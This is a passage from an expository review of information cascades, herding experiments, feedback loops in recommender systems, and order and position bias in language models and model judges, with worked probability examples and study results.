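Now suppose that three deciders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and that everyone knows this. If the most accurate one goes first, the other two should copy its choice, because its odds of being right are 9 to 1 and theirs are only 1.5 to 1 each. All three then always agree, and the majority is right 90% of the time.

If the expert goes last, the first two deciders follow their own signals. The expert does too, because even two opposing choices give odds of only 2.25 to 1 against her 9 to 1. The three votes are now independent, and the majority is right 79.2% of the time:

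0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The majority does worse because the two weaker deciders can outvote the expert. Her own answer is right 90% of the time in either order, so putting her last would not reduce the accuracy of a system that used the last decision instead of a vote.

In a pipeline of three deciders, putting the expert last makes the pattern of votes useful for judging how much confidence to place in the answer. If she goes first, agreement among all three reflects only her evidence, so the answer is no more reliable than if she had decided alone.

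| Votes when the expert goes last | How often this happens | How often the expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 95.3% |
| One of the others disagrees with her | 48% | 90% |
| Both others disagree with her | 18% | 80% |

A system that sends doubtful cases to a person could use the last row to choose them, whereas every case looks equally certain when the expert decides first.

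Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for society if the least accurate deciders go first, because a well-informed person late in the line can break a cascade. They also show that a slightly more accurate first decider can make nearly everyone after them less accurate. If the first person is 71% accurate and everyone else 70%, the second person defers to the first, and so does everyone later, so they are all right 71% of the time. If the first person is only 69% accurate, the second follows her own signal, later people learn from both, and those far down the line are right about 80% of the time.

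The system can also hide early choices for a while. Banerjee shows that, in a large enough population, people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. In the two-option model with 70% accuracy, if the first 11 people decide independently and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5% to 5.1%. That is lower than the 7.8% error rate of a simple majority vote among the 11, because later people still add their own evidence when the vote is close. But the first 11 each err 30% of the time, compared with an average of 20% if they could see the choices before theirs.

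### Very strong signals

The models above limit how strong a private signal can be. If every signal is 70% accurate, nobody has enough evidence to outweigh a public belief of 84.5%. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, prove that people can settle permanently on the wrong choice only if the strength of private signals is bounded. Without a bound, someone eventually receives a signal strong enough to outweigh any mistaken consensus. When that person chooses differently, the others can infer that the evidence was very strong, and they change their beliefs.

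Smith and Sørensen also distinguish a cascade from a herd, in which everyone makes the same choice from some point on. With signals of many different strengths, a herd must form even if a cascade never does. The two look identical from outside, but in a herd without a cascade, each further choice is still weak evidence, because a person with a strong enough signal would have chosen differently.

The condition is demanding because, however confident the public already is, there must be some chance of a signal that is stronger still. Most people's evidence can be weak, but if the stronger signals are very rare, a wrong consensus can last a long time before one appears. The result also depends on the deciders wanting the same thing. In the published version, Smith and Sørensen (2000) let preferences differ and find that learning can stall in another way, with each type of person forever divided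 between two choices and nobody able to learn anything decisive from the record. According to *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, economists have focused on the strength of signals mainly because they have studied cases with only two possible states of the world. With more states, the deciders' preferences also matter.

### Showing the evidence as well as the choice

A cascade loses information because a yes-or-no choice reveals little about the evidence behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see all earlier signals. The two models give identical results until a cascade begins. After that, someone who sees the earlier signals may still act against her own, but later people see her signal too, and a long enough run of opposing signals will change what people do. When signals are visible, the 11th person has the evidence of all 11, so she errs 7.8% of the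 time.

A more detailed choice can have much the same effect. Banerjee considers people who each have a noisy measurement of an unknown quantity and announce their best estimate of it. Because an estimate can take any value, the next person can infer exactly what evidence it reflects, and the estimates converge on the truth. He expects the same result whenever choices can vary as finely as the signals do. In the insurance example, a model that passes on "major, 55% likely" gives the next model much more information than one that passes on "major", provided the 55% reflects the evidence accurately.

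What people can see also affects whether better signals help. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, prove that better signals always improve everyone's decisions when people see past signals, but may not when people see only past choices. Better signals can change early choices so that they reveal less to later people. An improvement is certain to help everyone, whatever they are trying to achieve, only if the new signals are sometimes strong enough to settle the question. With only two signals and two choices, however, more accurate signals never hurt anyone, leaving exact ties aside.

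### How new information breaks a cascade

A small amount of new public information can break a cascade, however many people have joined it, because almost all of them have added no information. Suppose private signals are 70% accurate and people flip coins when the evidence is balanced. Once a cascade of adoptions has started, one unfavourable public report that is right only 57% of the time is enough to make the next person use her own signal again. If people instead follow their own signals when the evidence is balanced, the report must be as accurate as a private signal.

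Occasional public reports can make a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how often the line is in the correct cascade by the 1,000th person when private signals and public reports are both 75% accurate. The figure is 81% without reports, 86% with an average of one report per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

Once a cascade has begun, a report can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal anything that it could obscure. But a weak report that arrives before the first decision can make some people worse off, because early deciders may rely less on their own signals, so their choices reveal less. In the restaurant example, the 51% is almost worthless as evidence, yet it is enough to make the second person ignore her tip.

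### What people do in the laboratory

These results assume that everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does. Anderson and Holt tested whether people form cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with twice as many "a" balls as "b" balls and the other with the reverse, so a single draw pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Six people took turns privately seeing one draw from the same hidden urn and publicly guessing which urn it was. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also found substantial cascades when they rewarded people for agreeing with others.

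However, people herd less readily than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. The average person went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, most people didn't, and Weizsäcker calculates that they earned only 53% of the possible payoffs in those situations.

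The bias is probably real but smaller than that. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the recorded draws, although the experimenters had told participants the true accuracy. Chance variation in those draws could make sensible choices look like mistakes. Their results below use the true values and cover 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, a dataset that largely overlaps with Weizsäcker's.

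| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one's own signal being wrong at which half of people abandon it | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when following others is better | 44% | 60% |

Even in the new analysis, people chose correctly much more often when they should have followed their own signal (92% of the time) than when they should have followed others. Their mistakes reduced their earnings only slightly, however. They earned 87% of the possible payoff when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention one experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which the bias nearly disappeared, so its size may depend on the set-up.

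A person who overweights her own signal makes slightly worse choices, but others learn more from those choices. Suppose signals are 60% accurate. Perfect reasoners join a cascade once one option leads by two, and the cascade is wrong 30.8% of the time. People who abandon their own signal only when the odds against it reach 2 to 1 wait for a lead of three, and their cascades are wrong 22.9% of the time. The smaller bias that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found would have the same effect in this example. With 70% accuracy, neither bias would change anything, because a lead of two already puts the odds against an opposing signal at 2.33 to 1.

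People can also trust others too much when earlier choices share a source. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people decided in groups of four after seeing the choices of earlier groups. Members of a group had all seen the same history, so their choices partly reflected the same information, and a perfect reasoner would sometimes have chosen the opposite of what the previous group chose. Participants rarely did this, and on average they would have been more accurate if they had ignored everyone else.

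Agranov and colleagues' own experiment, with 606 participants, gives a more favourable picture of imitation. Over 20 rounds, participants guessed the majority colour in an urn with six balls of one colour and four of another, then saw a new private draw after each guess. Some conditions also showed them their group members' earlier guesses, draws, or both. People who saw the guesses of seven others did better than those who saw only their own draws, by 5.3 percentage points in early rounds and 9.6 in later ones. Those who saw the others' draws instead of their guesses did better still, as the theory predicts.

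The effect of group size was consistent with evidence being lost when people couldn't see each other's draws. When people saw both guesses and draws, groups of eight were right about 10 percentage points more often than groups of four. When they saw only guesses, the larger groups had no significant advantage, even though they had twice as much evidence.

In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by about 5 points when people saw the guesses as well as all the draws. The theory does not predict this gain. The guesses contained no new evidence, and people risked counting the same draws twice. The improvement came mainly when the two colours were nearly level and the count was easy to get wrong. In those cases, people chose the colour with more draws 79% of the time if they saw the guesses and 73% if they did not. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, people mostly ignored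 the guesses. All the draws-only sessions were online, while half the sessions with both kinds of information were in a laboratory, but the laboratory and online results were very similar where the researchers could compare them.

In the 1992 models, everyone processes evidence perfectly, so an earlier choice is useful only as a clue to hidden evidence. Real deciders make mistakes, so they can also use someone else's choice to check their own reasoning. In this experiment, other people's choices served as that check without suppressing the evidence, because every draw remained visible and people kept receiving new ones.

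## How early popularity shapes later recommendations

In the urn experiments, earlier choices could change how people judged the options but not which options they saw. A recommender system uses earlier choices to decide that too. It works in a loop:

1. The system ranks items, such as films or news articles, by how much it expects a person to like them.
2. The person looks at some of the items near the top and may choose one.
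3. The system logs the choice.
4. Engineers retrain the system on the longer log, and it produces the next ranking.

As the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, only recommended items receive feedback. A film that starts near the bottom may stay there because nobody sees it, and the log can't show whether people would have liked it.

Early popularity affects later choices through exposure, meaning whether a person sees an item at all, and judgement, meaning how she values an item she has seen. Her judgement may be influenced by a visible download count or rating. Even a person who disagrees with a popularity count can't choose an item she never sees.

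### Correcting clicks for position

Search engines have the same problem, because people click mostly on the top results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use a position-based click model, in which a click requires that the user examines a result and that it appeals to her:

P(click) = *p*ᵣ × *a*

Here *p*ᵣ is the probability that a user examines the result at rank *r*, and *a* is the probability that the result appeals to someone who examines it.

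Suppose everyone examines the first result, which appeals to 30% of users, and only 10% examine the tenth, which appeals to 60%. In 1,000 searches, the first result gets 300 clicks and the tenth gets 60. A system that ranks results by clicks will keep the first result on top, although the tenth appeals to twice as many users.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the user examined that position. Each click on the tenth result then counts as ten, so the totals become 300 and 600. This works on average because *p*ᵣ cancels: (*p*ᵣ × *a*) / *p*ᵣ = *a*. But *p*ᵣ must be above zero for every relevant result, because no weight can recover the appeal of a result that nobody had a chance to see.

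The system also needs good estimates of *p*ᵣ. Joachims and colleagues obtained them on a live search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21. The same article then appeared at different ranks, so the drop in its click rate at lower ranks measured the effect of position alone. Users were about 12% as likely to examine the least visible positions as the first.

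Weighting makes the data noisier, because a few clicks on rarely seen results can count for a lot. In tests with simulated clicks, the unweighted method, which ignores position, worked better when clicks were scarce. With more clicks, the weighted method kept improving while the unweighted one hardly did, since extra data doesn't remove a consistent bias. Limiting the weights helped when clicks were scarce. In the live search engine, the weighted method produced significantly better rankings than the existing hand-tuned formula, as measured by real users' clicks.

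This simple model accounts for exposure but leaves out trust bias, the tendency to consider a result more relevant because it ranks high. Joachims and colleagues suggest handling this by letting the chance of clicking on an examined result also depend on its position.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of cumulative advantage, in which an early lead helps produce a larger one. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. If the colours stand for two songs, each new listener copies a random earlier choice.

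The chance of drawing black twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the same is true of red. One ball of each colour, in either order, also has a chance of 1/3. More generally, any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* black ones has probability

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the total probability of *k* black draws is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. In the long run, the share of black balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) points out that the share becomes practically fixed in each run, but at a value that differs from run to run.

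Early draws largely determine the long-run share of black. The first draw moves that share from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. If eight of the first ten draws are black, black has a 97% chance of having the larger share in the long run.

Even so, both colours keep appearing. But if popular options attract more than their proportional share of new choices, one option can take over. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count, every draw after some point gives the same colour. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general condition for such a takeover.

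Neither colour is better, so the urn shows how large differences in popularity can arise without any difference in quality. It doesn't cover cases where people also have their own preferences.

### Eight parallel music markets

A song goes through the real market only once, so it is hard to tell whether a hit was good or lucky. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem by running the same market several times. Their experiment, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked.

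Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used their downloads as an independent baseline measure of each song's appeal. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

The researchers ran this design twice. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so download counts did not affect their position. In the other, people in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top, so popularity also affected how prominently each song appeared.

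In both experiments, popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent baseline. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recalculated the human results in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* and found that the Gini coefficient rose by 0.15 with the grid and 0.31 with the ordered list. The coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal market shares and close to 1 when one song has nearly the whole market.

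Success was also less predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured how much a song's market share differed between two worlds and compared that difference with the one between random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed more, especially with the ordered list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well early choices and independent appeal predicted a song's success:

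| Correlation in the human data | Random grid | List ordered by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Market share among the first 30 participants and among later ones | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Market share in the eight worlds and in the independent baseline | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Appeal was a better predictor than popularity among the first 30 participants when items appeared in a grid, but a worse one when they appeared in a list ordered by popularity. This suggests that early popularity matters much more when it also determines what people see first, although the change from a grid to a list may have contributed to the difference.

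However, the grid experiment doesn't completely isolate judgement, because participants listened to fewer than four songs on average and could use the counts to decide which ones to try.

### One arbitrary vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how a single early vote affected comments on a real news website. In a five-month experiment with 101,281 readers' comments, they gave some an up-vote and others a down-vote at random, so comment quality could not explain any later difference between the groups.

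According to MIT News (2013), the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote in the experiment was 32% more likely to vote it up. The final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes led some readers to add down-votes and others to add up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out.

In a *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor (2013) reports that the same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes after seeing a positive rating, so at least part of the up-vote's effect on ratings came from changed opinions. Taylor found little evidence that the up-vote raised ratings by drawing in readers who tend to vote positively.

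Positive votes led to more positive votes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics or IT. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked whether up-votes and down-votes might have differed in their effects because users of this particular site were generally positive.

### The drift back towards appeal

These experiments show that early popularity influences people, but not that the effect is permanent. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. The later half's ranking was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds.

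| Average correlation with the independent ranking | Random grid | List ordered by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| First half of downloads | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Second half of downloads | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Second-half benchmark without social influence | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The benchmark is below 1 because even independent listeners produce slightly different rankings by chance. The second half almost reached the benchmark with the grid, but a clear gap remained with the ordered list when the experiment ended.

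The two analyses are compatible because Salganik and colleagues measure how unpredictable a song's market share is, while van de Rijt measures how unpredictable its rank is. A slightly better song can rank first in every world and still be a huge hit in one and a modest success in another.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through an experiment with 12,207 people, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt found that whenever the reversal had put a worse song ahead of a better one, the better song then gained ground. In one of the two groups shown reversed counts, the song that had been most popular got 99 downloads from later participants, compared with 58 for the song that had swapped places with it.

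According to van de Rijt, an inferior option keeps its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose it on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick it. If its popularity raises the next person's chance of choosing it halfway from 15% to 95%, that chance is 55%. This is a strong influence, but the option's share still falls because 55% is below 95%.

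In the Pólya urn, the chance of drawing a colour always equals its current share, so there is no tendency to drift in either direction. Now suppose that each person's chance of choosing an option is a weighted average:

*w* × (current share) + (1 − *w*) × (share among independent choosers)

For any weight *w* below 1, the current share eventually returns to the independent one, but this can take very long. After *n* choices, the expected gap between the two shares is roughly proportional to *n*^−(1 − *w*). To halve the gap, the total number of choices must grow to four times its current value when *w* is 0.5, and to about a thousand times when *w* is 0.9. An inferior product can therefore stay ahead for years, even in a market that would eventually correct itself.

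To test whether people would fully correct a false early lead, van de Rijt ran a new online experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of music. The less appealing option, which 31 to 41% of participants choosing independently picked, started with a false 93% share of earlier votes. When everyone saw both options, the more appealing one won a majority in all seven cases.

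A smaller group of about 550 people saw only the options that two random predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the participant automatically got it too. If 93% of predecessors had chosen one option, only 13% of people would see both options. In this group, the inferior option stayed dominant in two of the seven cases.

If the inferior option has share *s* and people who see both options choose it with probability *c*, its chance of being the next choice is *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*c*. This is higher than *s* whenever *c* is above one half. In the two cases that locked in, *c* was 54% and 55%. A 55% chance would be far too low to sustain a 93% share if everyone saw both options, but it is enough to increase that share further when exposure is restricted. This is strong evidence that limited exposure can preserve an early mistake that people would otherwise correct, although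 few real systems restrict choice so severely.

### Simulations of the full loop

None of these human experiments included a recommender that learned each person's tastes from their clicks. Researchers have mostly studied that feedback loop with simulated users, because they rarely have access to commercial platforms.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. Each round, every user chose one new item based on their preferences and the item's rank. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as attractive as the top item to be chosen instead. Popularity did not directly affect users' judgement, so it could influence their choices only through exposure.

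When the recommender learned from users' choices only once, similar users chose more of the same items, but only briefly. When it retrained after every round, their choices became more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in satisfaction. Users whose choices became most alike generally lost the most satisfaction. Retraining may not explain the whole difference, because the retrained systems started recommending after 10 rounds and the others after 50.

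In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation that started from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a program added recommended films to users' histories and retrained the recommender. With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and fewer different films were recommended across all users.

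The recorded tastes of men and women also converged. The profiles of women, who had provided only a quarter of the ratings, changed more than those of men. The system's data changed, not anyone's real preferences, so a recommender that learns from such data may become worse at predicting what people like.

Mansoury and colleagues' results probably overstate how strongly real users would respond. Their simulated users picked films by rank alone, so they could never reject a highly ranked film they disliked. In the Music Lab experiments, that kind of resistance brought popularity back towards appeal. Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users accurate knowledge of their own preferences and still found a growing effect, so their simulation is better evidence that the exposure channel is enough to produce the effect. Neither simulation shows how large the effect is on a real platform.

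The loop can also distort the tests meant to detect it. Chaney and colleagues note that researchers commonly use film ratings from MovieLens, a website that recommends films. A new system that resembles the MovieLens recommender will tend to score well, because people rated films that MovieLens had shown them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* adds that a test on a fixed dataset can find an existing bias but can't show how it grows when the system keeps learning from its own results.

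### Exploration and recommenders built on language models

A recommender can weaken the loop by exploring, which means occasionally showing items other than those it predicts are best. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes bandit algorithms, which add controlled randomness to learn more about uncertain items. Exploration also gives neglected items some chance of being seen, which inverse propensity weighting requires. However, some people get worse recommendations while the system learns.

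*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) proposes that a system explore more when it is uncertain what a user wants. This could particularly help groups that have provided little data. Poor recommendations lead them to click less, which gives the system even less to learn from. The paper also argues for measuring fairness over many rounds, because a small initial difference between groups can grow.

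Early popularity can affect recommendations in a new way when the recommender is built on a language model. A conventional system puts popular items where people will see them, but people still judge the items themselves. When a language model reads popularity counts, the counts may influence its own judgement before anyone sees the list. Hashemi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured popular items when ranking recommendations. When they repeated Music Lab with language models, they generally found stronger herding than in the human data.

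Hiding the counts from the model would stop them from influencing it directly, but popularity would still affect which items users see. Many recommenders first select a small set of candidates and then rank them. If past clicks determine the candidates, even a good ranking model can't recommend an item that had too few clicks to be selected.

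## The order in which a language model reads its evidence

A language model that ranks ten films receives them as a list, which must have some order. Changing only that order can change the model's ranking, even if the list contains no popularity counts.

### Why order can change an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most of them, a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. If a prompt lists options A to D, the model processes A without information from the other three, but D with information from A, B and C. Swapping A and D therefore changes how the model represents both.

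The mask explains how order can have an effect, but it does not by itself determine which positions benefit. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that masking favours early tokens in models with many layers, while the signals that mark each token's position partly offset this by favouring nearby tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds to the analysis the connections that carry each token's own information from layer to layer. Together, masking, position signals and these connections often give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle.

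These derivations concern simplified models, and experiments have tested only parts of them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) describes the weak middle as structurally inevitable and reports that it deepened during the first 100 training steps of a small model. But *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts made a larger model better at finding information in the middle, so the architecture alone does not determine the size of the effect.

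There is direct evidence that the order of options in training data affects a model's sensitivity to order. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for four rounds on the same multiple-choice data, either keeping the options in the same order or reshuffling them each round. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions it got right in every order tested. The gap was 14.2 percentage points with a fixed order and 9.5 with reshuffling. It is still conjecture that ordering conventions in ordinary text have the same effect on large models.

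A model can give stable answers while still representing order internally. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models shuffled rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for G(F(3)). The more accurate models represented different orders more distinctly, though this correlation doesn't show that representing order helps.

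### Examples and premises

Early studies found that order had large effects. According to *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), Lu and colleagues showed in 2021 that no single order of worked examples was best for all models or tasks. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, performance fell by more than 30% when the premises of reasoning problems no longer followed the order of the reasoning steps.

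The best order of premises also differs between models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested older models on inferences that combine a general premise, such as "birds fly", with a specific one. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models commit fewer fallacies, as it often does with people.

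Newer tests suggest that the order of examples matters less on easy tasks. Paruchuri and colleagues found no reliable effect from reordering worked examples in school mathematics problems.

### Answer options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports a simple case in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered "A" in all four orders tested, so it was right only when heat came first. In two of the other orders, it gave heat a probability of 44% and the option in first position 56%, so a modest preference for the first position was enough to change the answer.

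Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by putting the correct option in the same position on every question, then repeating the test for each position. They did the same with documents, placing the only one that contained the answer at each of five positions in turn in a list of 20. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions in English.

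| Model | Options, direct answer | Options, step-by-step answer | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The gap was generally smaller for larger models and when models answered step by step. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, were nearly unaffected. The improvement was less reliable in other languages, and GPT-5.2 still had a 20.8-point gap in Chinese when it answered step by step.

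Reasoning may help less when there is no correct answer to work out. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), all four small models tested showed stronger position bias when they explained their choice before stating it, and in one model the bias also reversed direction.

As in Xie and Alanwar's batches, average accuracy can hide changes to individual answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on 1,700 difficult questions. Five used low reasoning settings, and the sixth chose its own effort within a low limit. Reversing the order of the options changed 170 of GPT-6.1-sol's answers. Of these, 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong answer to another, so the model's score rose by only six questions.

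Song and colleagues then compared eight different orders with eight repeats of the original order. Reordering raised the share of questions whose answer changed at least once by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points across the six models. Even with the order fixed, GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 18% of questions. Most of the instability in these models therefore came from something other than order.

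The result was very different for Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option without writing out any reasoning. Reordering raised its share of changed answers by about 26 points. Decision models are fast and cheap, so developers use them inside larger systems to route documents or choose an agent's next tool.

Liu and colleagues found order effects in all ten decision models they tested. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that decline comes from the measure, because Liu's team tested as many orders as there were options, and each extra order is another chance to fail. However, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared only two orders and also found more changes as the number of options grew. The changes were mostly among the few highest-ranked options and were more common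 when the model was uncertain.

### Documents in a long input

In the best-known work on long inputs, Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the document containing the answer to different positions. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when that document was in the middle. The small differences in the table's last column show that this problem has largely disappeared when models look for one fact among 20 documents.

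The effect of position can still be severe when the task itself is in the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a mathematics problem within about 8,000 tokens of other text. When the problem was in the middle, one Qwen model solved only 4% of the problems and Kimi k2.5 solved 40%. Repeating the problem at the end takes little extra compute, and it brought all nine models to within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, this remedy fully worked for only two of the four models whose accuracy had dropped.

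Order also matters more when the answer depends on the whole input. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short items, such as positive and negative reviews, and asked which label was more common. The split was always 1,100 to 900, and two screening models had labelled every item correctly when shown it alone. Still, for every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst of seven arrangements. Each arrangement had only about 30 tests, so choosing the best and worst exaggerates the gap, and two models rarely finished an answer. But models usually did best when the majority items came first.

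The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because many of them judged the list by its beginning. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning records that ended in wrong answers, and 72% mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Such records may omit some of the processing, however. Telling the models to consider every item did not consistently help. Labelling each item separately and counting the labels would avoid the problem. Even with random errors on 10% of items, the chance of getting the wrong majority would be about one in a billion.

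Paruchuri and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult medical questions, giving it the retrieved evidence in six different orders. When they raised the model's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, the share of questions on which its answer changed across orders fell from 41% to 28%. In a separate comparison with an intermediate limit, answers changed on 20% of questions across six orders and on 11% across six repeats of one order, so some order effect probably remained.

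### Models as judges

Developers often ask one model to choose the better of two answers written by others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judge models each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for seven models, including GPT-5.4, so those models may do better in normal use.

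Asking the same judge again in the same order doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge but also the most repeatable, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1.

The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) the same model favoured the second position in 794 of the 908 comparisons of summaries that showed an order effect, and the first position in only one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position matters mostly when two texts are close in quality. This may help explain why verdicts in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, were inconsistent 31% of the time on average when the answers were swapped.

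### What swapping removes

Suppose a judge compares answers from two systems, X and Y, on 100 questions, and each system has the better answer on 50. On 70 questions, the judge picks the same answer in either order, and is right on 60 and wrong on 10. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first. Errors and order-dependent choices affect both systems equally. This judge has a position bias of 15 points by Norman and colleagues' measure.

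If X always comes first, it wins 65 of the 100 comparisons, which include half of the 70 consistent ones and all 30 inconsistent ones. After swapping, each system has 35 consistent wins, so X's unfair advantage disappears, but this doesn't show whether the judge is accurate.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Both orders, with a coin flip when they disagree | 75 | 25 | 0 |
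| Both orders, accepting only verdicts that agree | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Judging each pair in both orders and flipping a coin when the verdicts disagree makes the comparison between systems fair, but it doubles the number of judgments without making individual verdicts more accurate. Accepting only verdicts that are the same in both orders, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does when comparing systems, raises accuracy to 86% among those verdicts. The other 30 cases need another judge. The 10 consistent mistakes also remain, because an error caused by something other than position, such as a preference for a confident tone, appears in both orders.

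Averaging the judge's probabilities can recover some of the lost verdicts. Suppose it gives the better answer an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, but the average is 60%, which favours the right answer. In log-odds, position adds a bias *b* to the judge's underlying preference *q* when the answer comes first and subtracts it when the answer comes second:

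((*q* + *b*) + (*q* − *b*)) / 2 = *q*

The bias cancels completely only if it is equally strong in both orders, and *q* may be wrong. Most of the providers Norman and colleagues used also don't give access to the necessary probabilities.

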